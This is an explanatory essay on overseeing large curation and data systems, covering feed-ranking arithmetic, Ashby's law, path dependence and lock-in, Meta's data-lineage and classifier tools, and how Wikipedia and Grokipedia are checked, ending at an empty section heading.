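# Oversight of Large Information Systems and Lock-in from Algorithmic Curation

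## How curation systems work, and what oversight and lock-in mean

Algorithmic curation is the selection and ordering of information by software instead of by an editor or the reader. Search engines do it when they rank web pages, social networks when they fill a feed, and shops and streaming services when they suggest the next purchase or song. Chatbots do it in a looser sense when they compose one answer from many documents. Recommender systems do much of this curation by predicting what a user will respond to and ordering items accordingly. Because curation systems now select much of what people read, researchers and regulators ask whether anyone can still oversee them, how reliance on them changes what people know and decide, and whether they can keep a society locked into a poor choice long after its causes have gone.

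### Why software took over selection

Curation addresses a problem older than the web. In his talk *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Herbert Simon (1971) argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Therefore "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and somebody has to divide that attention among more sources than it can cover. Deeshaa's *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention* (2015) reprints the passage.

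Editors and librarians could sort material themselves while there was little enough for people to go through. The internet passed a zettabyte, or 10²¹ bytes, in 2012, according to *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (Krauth, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Berkeley. A person who read 250 words a minute, sixteen hours a day, for eighty years would finish about 42 billion bytes of plain text, so reading a zettabyte of it would take some 24 billion lifetimes. Most of the internet was video and data, which would take less time to go through, but still more than people could manage.

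Simon's point applies to overseers as much as to readers. Someone who wants to check what a feed shows to a hundred million people has the same sixteen waking hours a day as each of them, so they have to rely on samples, summaries and more software.

### How a ranking system orders posts

Platforms differ in the details and often keep them secret, but a simplified feed ranker works in four steps.

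The system first gathers candidates. Running an elaborate model on every post would take too much computation, so simpler programs (Krauth calls them nominators) narrow the posts to a manageable pool. One might fetch recent posts from accounts the user follows, another posts that similar users liked, and a third posts resembling those the user has read before. The user will not see a post that the nominators miss, even if it would have scored well later.

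Next, a model estimates for each candidate the probability that this particular user will take each of several actions, such as liking it, replying to it or sharing it. The estimates come from records of what users did before. The software then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + (share weight × chance of a share)

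The probabilities come from data, but people choose the weights, either directly or by setting a target that another program tunes the weights to meet. A weight reflects how much the company wants an action to happen. Some actions, such as hiding a post, can have a negative weight.

Finally, the system sorts the posts by score and applies rules that may reorder them, such as a rule against showing two posts in a row from the same account.

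This example uses invented numbers for three posts and one reader. A like has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 4. The last two columns give the scores for reply weights of 2 and 5.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a share | Score, reply weight 2 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| News report | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
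| Political argument | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

At the lower reply weight, the reader sees the photograph, then the news, then the argument. At the higher weight, the argument moves from last to first. The posts and the reader are the same, and the engineers who raised the weight may only have wanted more conversation. The effect of changing the weight is also hard to guess from the formula. As the reply weight rises from 2, the argument overtakes the news at about 2.1 and the photograph at about 2.6, and above 6 the news also overtakes the photograph. Changing this one weight can therefore put three posts in four different orders, and a real system has many more weights and hundreds or thousands of posts to rank.

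The re-ordering rules can also change which post comes first. If the reader has just scrolled past another post from the account that posted the political argument, the rule against consecutive posts from the same account moves the argument down to second place. An auditor who knew every weight and probability but didn't know about this rule would predict the wrong order.

A system's output also shapes users' behaviour, and the record of that behaviour becomes its next input, creating a feedback loop. A post at the top gets more replies than it would lower down, partly because more people see it. Unless engineers correct for position, the next version of the model learns that posts of this kind attract replies.

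### Governability: to see, to change, to foresee

Governability is the degree to which the people responsible for a system can see what it does, change it, and predict the effect of the change. They can have some of these abilities without the others, and recommender systems make each one harder in a different way.

The effects of curation systems are hard to observe, even for insiders. Krauth points out that a company can observe user happiness or the quality of content only through stand-ins such as clicks and ratings, and that most outside researchers have to settle for still more indirect measures. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), which classifies 144 articles, adds that platforms routinely run controlled experiments on their own users but restrict outsiders' access to the results. The survey also separates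 effects on individuals from effects on the system as a whole, a distinction that matters for what an overseer looks at. If a music service introduces every listener to the same ten unfamiliar artists, each person's listening becomes more varied (individual diversity rises) while the listening of the whole population converges (collective diversity falls). An overseer who inspected users' screens one at a time could not detect the convergence, however many screens they inspected.

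Changing a real system is harder than in the worked example, where somebody edits a number. Krauth writes that even an experiment on a large platform can require intrusive software changes and the work of several teams, and may cost the company revenue. A regulator or a manager can have full authority to order a change that no one can make quickly.

Foresight is the hardest of the three. Krauth notes that the stages of a ranking pipeline are much harder to analyse together than one by one, and that creators adapt to whatever the system rewards. Using data on film ratings and music listening, he modelled creators who choose what to make so as to gain the most exposure. When the recommender explored more, spreading exposure beyond each user's closest matches, the creators converged on material with broad appeal. In the model, an engineer who increased exploration to get more variety would therefore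 get less, though real creators may be slower or less willing to change.

A trial on a small share of users does not fully solve the problem. Pappalardo and colleagues explain that people in the control group still feel the indirect effects of what the treated group does, which can bias the comparison. A trial may also fail to show how authors will respond to a full launch, because raising the reply weight for one user in a hundred gives them little reason to write differently, while raising it for everyone gives them more.

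### Ashby's law and the human overseer

Cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication, offers a general reason to expect trouble here. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist, set out the law of requisite variety in a textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" is the number of distinct states that something can take. A regulator, such as a thermostat or a pilot, tries to hold some essential quantity steady against disturbances. If it reacts in the same way to two disturbances that call for different reactions, the quantity drifts. So a regulator that is to block every disturbance needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances that matter. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* puts it as a formula:

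V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) is the variety left over in the quantity that should stay steady. K is buffering, the passive damping of disturbances before they need a response, such as a cap on how often users can forward a message. The subtraction works if variety is measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. With 64 kinds of disturbance (6 bits), 8 responses (3 bits) and no buffering, at least 3 bits remain, so the outcome will vary among at least eight values however well the regulator chooses its responses.

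Ashby's law does not rule out a committee governing a feed that serves a billion people. Only disturbances that threaten what the overseer wants to hold steady count, and two disturbances that can be corrected by the same response require only that one response. The regulator can also be a person together with software. A moderator who writes one filtering rule has in effect responded to every post the rule will ever catch. According to Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby also considered the "very large system", which is too big to specify fully and which people must regulate without ever wholly knowing it.

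The law does rule out precise control with only a few coarse settings. Software can supply the missing variety, but the overseers then have a second system to see, change and foresee, and must ask whether they can govern that one too. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* gives another reading alongside the usual one, in which the information available limits how well anyone can select among responses. On this reading, a thousand settings are of little use to someone who cannot tell which one the situation calls for. Conant and Ashby later offered a theorem that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, a formal requirement related to the ability to foresee.

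All of this is more useful as a checklist than as a proof about any actual company. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls applications of the law to human institutions "more art than science". No one has an agreed count of the disturbances facing a social network.

### Path dependence and lock-in

Overseers may be able to change a system and still be too late, because people have already adapted to the old version. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including accidental ones, and not only on present conditions. In the best-known example, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) asked why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard still reads QWERTYUIOP when nothing in a computer requires it.

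Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, filed for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine's typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, and he spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. Mechanics at Remington, the arms maker, finished the layout in 1873. They moved the R into the top row, which let a salesman type TYPE WRITER from that row alone. In David's account, QWERTY's success was still not guaranteed. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals were selling typewriters that had no typebars to jam. One competing layout, the "Ideal", had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

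David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which its inventors adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. A typewriter was now worth more if many typists knew its layout, and a layout was more worth learning if many offices owned the machine, which David calls technical interrelatedness. Each new QWERTY typist lowered the cost of using QWERTY for everyone else. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists' investment in learning a layout was nearly irreversible, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence*, new railway lines have likewise nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connect to, even where engineers favoured another.

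The economist W. Brian Arthur supplied a mathematical model, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). People arrive one at a time, choose technology A or B, and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and an outside observer knows everything except the order in which they arrive. Each technology improves as more people adopt it. For someone who leans towards A, the payoffs are:

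- from A: a + r × (number who already chose A)
- from B: b + r × (number who already chose B)

Here a is larger than b, and r measures how much each adoption helps. This person chooses B over A once B's lead exceeds (a − b)/r. With invented values of a = 10, b = 8 and r = 0.1, the threshold is a lead of 20. Beyond it, everybody chooses B, including those who would have preferred A, and each newcomer widens the gap. The same holds in reverse for A. Until one side crosses its threshold, the lead moves up and down at random, like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. If people keep arriving, the lead will eventually cross one of the thresholds with probability one.

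Four properties follow. The winner need not be the better technology. Small taxes or subsidies cannot dislodge it, because its lead keeps growing. The observer can calculate each technology's odds but cannot predict which will win. The order in which early adopters arrive, which might have depended on minor events, permanently decides the result. If popularity makes a technology worse, as when hydroelectric power runs out of good dam sites, none of this happens, and in Arthur's model the two technologies settle at roughly equal shares.

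Lock-in is a path-dependent state that persists because leaving it is difficult or because the system keeps reproducing it, even where an alternative would be better. The web page *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* briefly gives a game-theoretic version, in which lock-in is a Nash equilibrium that is not Pareto-efficient. Nobody gains by leaving alone, but a joint move could help some people and harm none.

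Hysteresis, a related idea, means that an effect remains after its cause has gone. Economists have used it mostly to explain why unemployment stays high after a recession ends. In a feed, a ranking change might introduce a user to fifty new accounts, which she follows and still has in her feed after the company reverses the change. This could be a lasting benefit, or it could be lock-in if she would be better off without the accounts but never gets round to unfollowing them.

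### The objection that few of these outcomes are mistakes

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis argued that this literature conflates three claims of very different strength. They illustrated the claims with the contest between the VHS and Beta videocassette formats.

First-degree path dependence means that early choices have lasting effects. If VHS and Beta were equally good and chance decided between them, early choices shaped the outcome but left no one worse off. In second-degree path dependence, the outcome is regrettable, but nobody could have known that at the time. Beta, for example, might have proved better years later. Third-degree path dependence is a remediable error, in which people end up with the worse option even though somebody knew, or could have known, of a better one that was feasible to reach. They argue that only third-degree path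 dependence shows that a market has failed.

Liebowitz and Margolis expect such errors to be rare because each one is a business opportunity. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, so everyone picks A, even though B would become the better choice once enough people had adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis recast the technologies as two towns competing for firms, each with a single landowner who will collect the eventual gains as rent. If 100 firms are coming, the owner of town A can afford to spend up to 1,450 on attracting them and the owner of town B up to 2,090. Town B's owner can therefore outbid town A's and attract enough firms that others follow. A patent or a brand can similarly let a technology's owner collect the later gains, which gives the owner a reason to subsidize early adopters.

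Their history of the video recorder supports the same conclusion. Sony put Betamax on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Betamax and VHS were technically close, but the larger VHS cassette held more tape, and buyers wanted to record whole films and football games. They preferred VHS despite Sony's early lead, and by mid-1979 it was outselling Beta by more than two to one in the United States.

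The keyboard example remains disputed. David relied on wartime US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on the rival Dvorak layout recovered the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that their earlier work on the keyboard's history does not support the story of a harmful accident. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that QWERTY and its European variants were efficient adaptations to their users' needs. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, answered Liebowitz and Margolis that their three-degree scheme is of limited use to historians and misleading as a guide to policy.

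Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of getting everyone to switch together like any other cost, so when it exceeds the benefit of switching, they no longer count the outcome as an error. That is a fair test of whether a market failed, but it is less useful to an overseer, who may need to know that an arrangement arose by chance and will not correct itself, regardless of blame. Their argument also requires an owner who profits from correcting the error. Arthur's model has no owners, and they are right to criticize it for that. Feeds and search engines do have owners, but those owners gain mostly through revenue. They profit from fixing a ranking that loses advertisers, but may not profit from fixing one that leaves readers worse informed if those readers keep scrolling.

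### Telling lock-in from ordinary persistence

To show that a curation system has produced lock-in, researchers need to know whether the outcome depended on early accidents. This is hard to tell from a single history, because the song or website at the top may be the best one. The clearest evidence comes from starting several separate groups of users under the same conditions and checking whether different items become popular in each group.

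Another way to test for lock-in is to remove the cause and see whether the effect persists, as researchers did with the ranked feed on X. If people return to their earlier behaviour, the system influenced them but did not lock them in. If they don't, there is hysteresis, meaning that the effect outlasts its cause. Its duration still matters, because a habit that fades in a month is only a weak form of lock-in.

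Whether the alternative is better is often the hardest thing to establish, and it depends on who is judging. The best ranking can differ depending on whether the measure is revenue, accuracy, enjoyment or the variety of what a population reads. The distinction between regret and remediable error matters here because a company that could not have known the effect of a design is in a different position from one that measured the harm and kept the design.

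Social networks can lock users in the same way older products did. A user who stays on one because her friends are there is in much the same position as an office that bought QWERTY keyboards because typists knew the layout. The feedback loop is a better candidate for something new, since a recommender retrains on its users' clicks and a chatbot may learn from its users' conversations, while a keyboard's layout doesn't change in response to what its owner types. But even the feedback loop has a precedent in a 1991 model by the economist Robin Cowan, which Liebowitz and Margolis describe. In that model, each trial of a technology both improves it and reduces doubt about its merits, so a rival that nobody tries stays unproven and can lose even if it is better. A post that the ranker never shows is in the same position as that rival. However, a system that selects what someone reads every day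 might also change that person's tastes, which the technologies in Cowan's model did not do.

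## Facebook's data: engineers who could not trace where it went

In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team warned the company's leaders in a memo that the company could not reliably control where users' data went. In April 2022, after the parent company had renamed itself Meta, the memo leaked to Motherboard, Vice's technology site, which published a retyped version to protect its source. The engineers were preparing for what they called a "tsunami" of privacy laws. One already in force, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), includes a rule called purpose limitation, which requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbids them to reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Facebook had, for example, used phone numbers that people supplied to secure their accounts for friend suggestions and advertising, and it stopped only after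 journalists at Gizmodo and academic researchers exposed the practice.

The engineers wrote that Facebook lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data. They therefore could not confidently promise regulators that "we will not use X data for Y purpose", although regulators expected such promises. They compared users' data to a bottle of ink and Facebook's open data systems to a lake. Once the ink is in the lake, nobody can put it back in the bottle or confine it to the permitted parts of the lake.

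According to Information Age's *Facebook has lost control of your data*, the engineers wanted "closed form systems", in which the company could list and control every type of data, every use and every output. Facebook had been planning to attach policies to individual pieces of data, so the policies would follow the data from system to system. The engineers doubted that this would satisfy regulators and proposed a single choke point for everything entering the advertising systems. Carroll (2022) pointed out in *Leak Reveals Facebook Data Management At Odds with GDPR* that they also expected a filter for users who had opted out to take "multiple years" to build.

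Meta replied that the memo did not describe the company's "extensive processes and controls", so it was "simply inaccurate to conclude that it demonstrates non-compliance". That is a reasonable legal point, since engineers asking for investment will focus on what is missing. But the reply does not address the engineers' claim that they could not make such promises with confidence. Company representatives told Motherboard that Facebook did not yet have technical control over every piece of data, though it had some mechanisms for this, such as an opt-out flag that travels with the data.

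### The hearing in March 2022

Two Facebook engineers described much the same problem in a lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The court had ordered Facebook to hand over what it had collected about the plaintiffs. Facebook mostly supplied data that any user could get from its "Download Your Information" tool and argued that the rest fell outside the case. In 2020 the judge ruled that Facebook had supplied too little, and that it also had to disclose the data it gathered by tracking people across the internet and the predictions it made about them.

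Daniel Garrie, a court-appointed expert, then tried to find out where 55 Facebook subsystems might hold personal data. The Intercept (2022) reported the answers from an unsealed court transcript. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, did not believe any single person could answer the question, and thought even a team would need significant effort. Garrie said that somebody must have a diagram. Zarashaw replied that Facebook's engineers produced few such documents and that "the code is its own design document often", which had terrified him too when he joined. When Garrie asked how to find out which systems held data that machines had inferred about users, Zarashaw said he did not know. He also had no easy way to check whether the download tool was complete, because finding the gaps would take more work than building the tool had taken.

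In Motherboard's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don’t Know What They Do With Your Data*, Meta responded that nobody should be surprised if no single engineer can say where every piece of information is stored. This is fair, and probably true of any large company. A better test is whether a team could assemble the answer with reasonable effort. Zarashaw's testimony suggests that one could for a narrow question, so The Intercept went too far in calling Facebook an "unknowable machine". A company resisting disclosure also has an interest in making the search sound difficult. A former employee who reviewed the memo for Motherboard said the mess gave Facebook legal cover, since it could plausibly claim not to know what it had. But the engineers who wrote the memo had no such motive, because they were writing for their own leadership.

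### Why possible flows outgrow reviewers

The memo attributed the problem to a "culture of open systems" meant to empower contributors, according to CPO Magazine. Open sharing let teams develop products quickly by building on data that other teams had collected. But the data could also reach teams that did not know why users had provided it.

Data often changes as it moves between services. A service might receive a list of a user's two religions and record only that the list has two entries. Someone searching the logs for "Catholic" would not find that record, although it derives from religious data. Field names don't help much either, since a field called "age" can hold a person's age or how many seconds a computer should keep a temporary file. Without design documents, an engineer has to read the code to find out which, and Facebook has billions of lines of code that other engineers keep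 changing.

The number of places to look also grows faster than the number of services. If three services handle profiles, friend suggestions and advertising, each can send data to the other two, which makes six possible direct links. A fourth service raises the number to twelve. In general, *n* services have *n* × (*n* − 1) possible links, and each new service adds two for every service already there. The table shows what happens if the company hires one reviewer for each service. It also gives the number of routes data could take from one given service to another, directly or through others, without visiting any service twice.

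| Services and reviewers | Possible direct links | Links per reviewer | Routes between two given services | Links if all data passes through one hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 109,601 | 20 |
| 55 | 2,970 | 54 | about 10⁷⁰ | 110 |

These are upper limits, and most pairs of services in a real company never exchange data. But if nobody has recorded which links exist, a reviewer has to check every possible one. Ashby's law of requisite variety predicts that reviewers will struggle to keep up, because each new reviewer adds a fixed capacity to respond while each new service adds more possible flows than the last one did. The final column shows that routing all data through a choke point would reduce 2,970 possible links to 110, though whoever guarded it would still need to know what the arriving data meant.

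Open sharing was also hard to abandon once thousands of systems relied on it. Meta has described how renaming one table column could have far-reaching effects downstream. Typewriter makers were in a similar position, since they could not change the keyboard without considering typists. Open sharing may still have been a sensible choice when Facebook made it, before the GDPR made it riskier to lose track of data. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the choice would then be regrettable but not necessarily an avoidable error.

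### A ranking fault that took months to find

Facebook's engineers had similar trouble tracing a fault in News Feed. The feed's software demotes some posts that the company does not delete, showing them to fewer people. These include posts from accounts that repeatedly share what outside fact-checkers have found to be misinformation. In October 2021, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. According to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), the software was distributing posts from these accounts instead of demoting them. Views of the posts rose by as much as 30 percent. The software also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

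For months, the engineers could not find the cause of the surge. It subsided after a few weeks and then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. According to internal documents, the fault dated from 2019, about two years before anyone noticed an effect. Unlike the engineers at the hearing, this team knew what the software was supposed to do and had measurements showing that it was failing to do so.

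Meta disputed the seriousness of the incident. Its spokesman Joe Osborne said the company had detected the problem five times, with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics" and no meaningful long-term effect. He also said the report "vastly overstated" the bug, according to The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022). According to the internal report, however, as much as half of all News Feed views were potentially at risk. Osborne added that only a "very small" number of posts were eligible for promotion or demotion, but gave no data, as Carpenter (2022) complained in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*.

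Both sides' figures could be correct. If posts due for demotion normally accounted for 5 in every 1,000 views (an invented number), a 30 percent rise would take them to 6.5. That would barely change a company-wide average but would add 1.5 million views for every billion. Without knowing the real starting share, outsiders cannot tell how much the fault mattered.

Carpenter concluded that governments or markets should make such companies smaller. He expected that if legislators forced companies to hand over internal documents, the companies would write fewer of them. His conclusion has some support, since splitting a company with 50 services into two equal halves cuts the possible internal links from 2,450 to 1,200. But the ranking fault arose inside a single product, so separating Facebook from Instagram would not obviously have made it easier to find.

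### The repair: tracing data and blocking it

Meta responded to the data problem with a set of tools it calls Privacy Aware Infrastructure, which builds on an inventory of the company's tables, logs and AI models. Engineers described how each was laid out and labelled the fields by meaning, so that a column of religious beliefs carries the same label in every system. Meta reports that the inventory covers more than 100 million schemas, or descriptions of a data set's structure, across more than 100 data systems. Thousands of engineers worked on it over several years.

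The next step is data lineage, a record of where a piece of data came from and everywhere it has gone. Meta illustrates the method with the religion that a user enters in a Facebook Dating profile. One set of tools analyzes the code without running it to find where the data could go, but produces false alarms because some of the code never runs. A second tool, Privacy Probes, samples live requests and compares the data that came in with what the software wrote out. If "Atheist" arrives and the same word appears in a log, the tool records a flow with high confidence. If two religions arrive and the log contains only the number two, it records a possible flow with low confidence for human reviewers to examine. Other tools read database queries and the settings of AI training jobs.

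Sampling can miss rare flows. If a flow occurs in 100 requests a day and the probes inspect one request in 1,000 (both invented figures), they have roughly a 10 percent chance of catching it on a given day and about a 95 percent chance over a month. Developers can also miss flows by wrongly excluding a data set as irrelevant. The tool then drops everything downstream of it too, which saves time but can hide a whole branch of relevant flows.

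Meta therefore relies on another tool, Policy Zones, to enforce the rules while the software is running. Meta explains it with data about bananas, which engineers may use for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. It works as follows:

1. An engineer labels the banana data, and the label brings the rules with it.
2. When a web request reads the data, Policy Zones flags a violation because it does not know the purpose of the request. The engineer labels the request as well, which creates a zone around it and the functions it calls.
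3. The software now checks each attempt to send the data elsewhere. If the destination serves a permitted purpose, the engineer labels it, so the rules continue to apply there. Otherwise the engineer cuts off the flow. The engineer can also approve a flow on the grounds that no banana data actually passes along it.
4. At first, the system only logs violations. Once the engineers have dealt with them, they switch on enforcement, and the software blocks any new forbidden flow, even one from code that somebody writes later.

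With Policy Zones, people write rules for kinds of data and purposes, and the software applies them to each link. When the company adds a fifty-sixth service, nobody has to inspect 110 new links by hand if the labels are right and the service supports Policy Zones. Meta acknowledges that some systems do not support it and still depend on older checks at individual points in the code. A complex requirement may also need work from hundreds or thousands of engineers. The approach closely resembles the travelling policies that the 2021 memo described as insufficient. Blocking flows in real time makes it stronger, but a wrong label will still let data through.

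In 2025, Meta described how it had extended these tools to generative AI, using its AI glasses as the example. Lineage now tracks a wearer's interactions from the web servers into the data warehouse, and then into training jobs and the models they produce. A training job can start only if its rules permit the use of every data set in it. Checking before training is useful because removing one person's data from a trained model is much harder than deleting it from a table. InfoQ's *Tracking and Controlling Data Flows at Scale in GenAI* reported that Meta's engineers argued that traditional review and approval were not designed for the scale and pace of this work. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) reported that the lineage system was processing billions of links by June 2026.

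### Language models that label the data

All of these controls depend on correct labels, and people cannot label millions of data sets by hand. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a classifier that combines fixed rules with a large language model. The rules settle about 85 percent of requests within milliseconds. The rest are new or ambiguous, and the language model handles them using roughly 400 times as much computation. It weighs evidence such as a field's lineage, the team that owns it and the code that uses it. For the "age" field that held a time limit for temporary files, better instructions to the model did not reliably correct the mistake, but showing it the relevant code and lineage did.

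When the model's decisions follow a stable pattern, the system proposes a new fixed rule. A person must approve any rule that could change the protection of sensitive data. People also decide the reference labels that engineers use to test the classifier, and they review cases in which its confidence is low or its three judges disagree. Each judge is a differently worded request to a second, larger language model, and the system uses the majority answer. Because the judges share a model, they may make the same mistakes, so their unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reviewers.

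Meta also reports some failures. In one test, engineers created a feedback loop by scoring the classifier against labels that the same model had produced earlier. The classifier appeared to improve, but a comparison with human-reviewed labels showed that it was drifting away from the policy. In another case, a bug made some rules fail silently and pass their cases to the language model, so the share of cases settled by rules seemed to have stopped growing even though engineers kept adding rules. Like the News Feed fault, this error showed up only as an odd measurement, but it was in software meant to help people oversee other software.

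### Human oversight, one level up

If the tools work as Meta describes, its engineers can now answer some of Garrie's questions much faster. They can look up which systems hold a given type of labelled data and follow it from one system to the next. They can also better predict a new rule's effect, because the logging stage shows which flows the rule would block before it takes effect.

But they see the data through the software. If the classifier mistakes people's ages for computer settings, Policy Zones would let the data through, and a reviewer would see no violation in the log. To discover the mistake, somebody would have to check the classifier itself. In this sense the repair moves human oversight from the data to the software that controls it.

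That is still progress if the software is easier to check than the data was. Its overall error rate is easier to check, because people can estimate it to within about three percentage points by checking a random sample of 1,000 labels by hand, whether the company has a million labels or a billion. This works less well for rare kinds of data. If one field in 1,000 contains religious beliefs, the sample will include about one such field, and a classifier that missed all of them could still be 99.9 percent accurate. Meta's engineers try to avoid this problem by seeking out rare and borderline examples and measuring errors separately for each category, but they can do this only for kinds of sensitive data they have already thought of.

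The people at this higher level work for Meta, and the evidence that the repair works comes from Meta's own engineers. Their posts explain the design in detail but omit what share of forbidden flows the tools miss and what share of sensitive fields the classifier mislabels. Evidence of the original problem became public through a leak and a lawsuit. Carroll, writing just after the leak, took the memo as a sign that European enforcement and auditing were inadequate.

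An outside auditor could test the repair without understanding every part of it by entering distinctive data into test accounts, searching for it and for anything derived from it, and comparing the results with Meta's lineage record. An auditor who checked purpose limitation by reading only the lineage record would be relying on the software under audit. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires independent audits of very large platforms.

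## Wikipedia and Grokipedia: two ways of overseeing millions of articles

Outsiders learned from a leak and a lawsuit how little Meta could trace. On Wikipedia, anyone can look up who changed a sentence, when, and what it said before. Volunteers write the encyclopedia, and a nonprofit, the Wikimedia Foundation, hosts it. Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025, covers many of the same topics, but a language model called Grok writes the articles and decides whether to accept corrections.

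Wikipedia and Grokipedia are both too large for one person to read in full. Fortune (2025) reported that Grokipedia had 885,279 articles at its launch and the English Wikipedia had over 7 million. Spending one minute on each of those 7 million articles, eight hours a day, would take a person about 40 years, and volunteers would keep making roughly two edits a second in the meantime. Almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), and more than 100,000 registered users are active on the English edition in a typical month. Grokipedia had passed 6 million articles by August 2026, and people can suggest changes to it but cannot make them directly.

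### How volunteers check an edit

Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately and checks them afterwards. The software keeps every version of an article, so undoing a bad edit usually takes less effort than making it. Registered users can put articles on a watchlist, which shows them each new change. A user watching the article on her home town may spot a false population figure the same day. Nobody assigns this work, so an article that interests no one may have no watchers.

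Bots deal with the crudest vandalism. ClueBot NG, which has patrolled the English edition since 2010, uses past examples to estimate how likely an edit is to be vandalism, and undoes the edit if the estimate passes a threshold. Its operators set the threshold by deciding how many good edits they are willing to undo by mistake. By their figures, the bot catches about 40 percent of vandalism at a limit of 1 good edit in 1,000, and about 55 percent at a limit of 2.5 in 1,000. If 700 of 10,000 edits were vandalism (an invented share), the bot would undo 280 of them and about 9 good edits at the stricter limit, or 385 and about 23 good edits at the looser one. The operators chose the stricter limit, which in this example would leave 420 bad edits for people and other tools to find.

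ClueBot NG went offline four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker used these outages to measure what it contributed. The bot mainly sped up the removal of bad edits, which stayed up almost twice as long without it but were eventually undone by other reviewers.

Other software only helps volunteers choose which edits to review. Edit-scoring models estimate the chance that an edit is damaging, and volunteers on patrol can start with the highest scores. This is a good use of their time, but they may never review an edit that a model wrongly scores as harmless. As with Meta's classifier, the reviewers depend on software that somebody else has to check.

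Administrators, who are volunteers chosen by other editors, can protect an article that keeps attracting bad edits, so that only established users can change it. They can also block users, but they have no special say over an article's content. Editors argue about content on the article's public talk page and can invite others to join. They also elect an Arbitration Committee to settle disputes over behaviour that nobody else can settle. The committee can ban people from a topic, but it does not decide which version of an article is right.

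### Hoaxes, small editions and the capture of Croatian Wikipedia

A false article that looks finished can get past all of these checks. In 2007, a user invented the "Bicholim conflict", a war between Portugal and the Maratha Empire in India. A volunteer reviewer rated the article "good", and it survived for more than five years before another editor looked up the books it cited and found they did not exist. In a 2016 study of known hoaxes, Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec found that editors had caught most of them quickly, but about one in a hundred had lasted more than a year. The study could only count hoaxes that had been caught, so the real share of long-lived ones is probably higher.

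Small editions have fewer people to notice problems. In 2020, a reader pointed out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written thousands of articles for the Scots Wikipedia, many of them in English with altered spellings. The Galician edition had 234,663 articles and 6 administrators in September 2026, or about 39,000 articles per administrator. It may be very well run, but losing two administrators would raise that figure to about 59,000.

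In a 2021 assessment quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, the Wikimedia Foundation found that a group of administrators had de facto control of Croatian Wikipedia from 2011 to 2020. They appeared to be "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", and they systematically produced articles containing "overt historical revisionism". Much of this material matched the narratives of the Croatian far right. The Foundation partly blamed the existence of separate editions for Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian, whose speakers can largely understand one another. A shared edition would have had more editors, who would have been less likely to agree about the region's history.

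Control of this kind can sustain itself. Administrators can block their critics, other critics give up, and the editors who remain choose the next administrators. This fits the definition of lock-in, although the Foundation eventually banned one of the administrators. Wikimedia's procedure for disputes across its projects had not solved the problem. The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, quoted the assessment's conclusion that this "evident failure" exposed a significant weakness in how the Wikimedia community governs itself.

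The edit histories were public in all of these cases, but there was no independent reviewer who knew the subject or the language and had the power to act. Hardly anyone who knew Scots was checking the Scots edition. Croatian critics could see the problem but had no power to fix it. Software that scores edits would not have helped much, since fluent prose with a plausible reference does not look like vandalism.

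### xAI's case for an encyclopedia without editors

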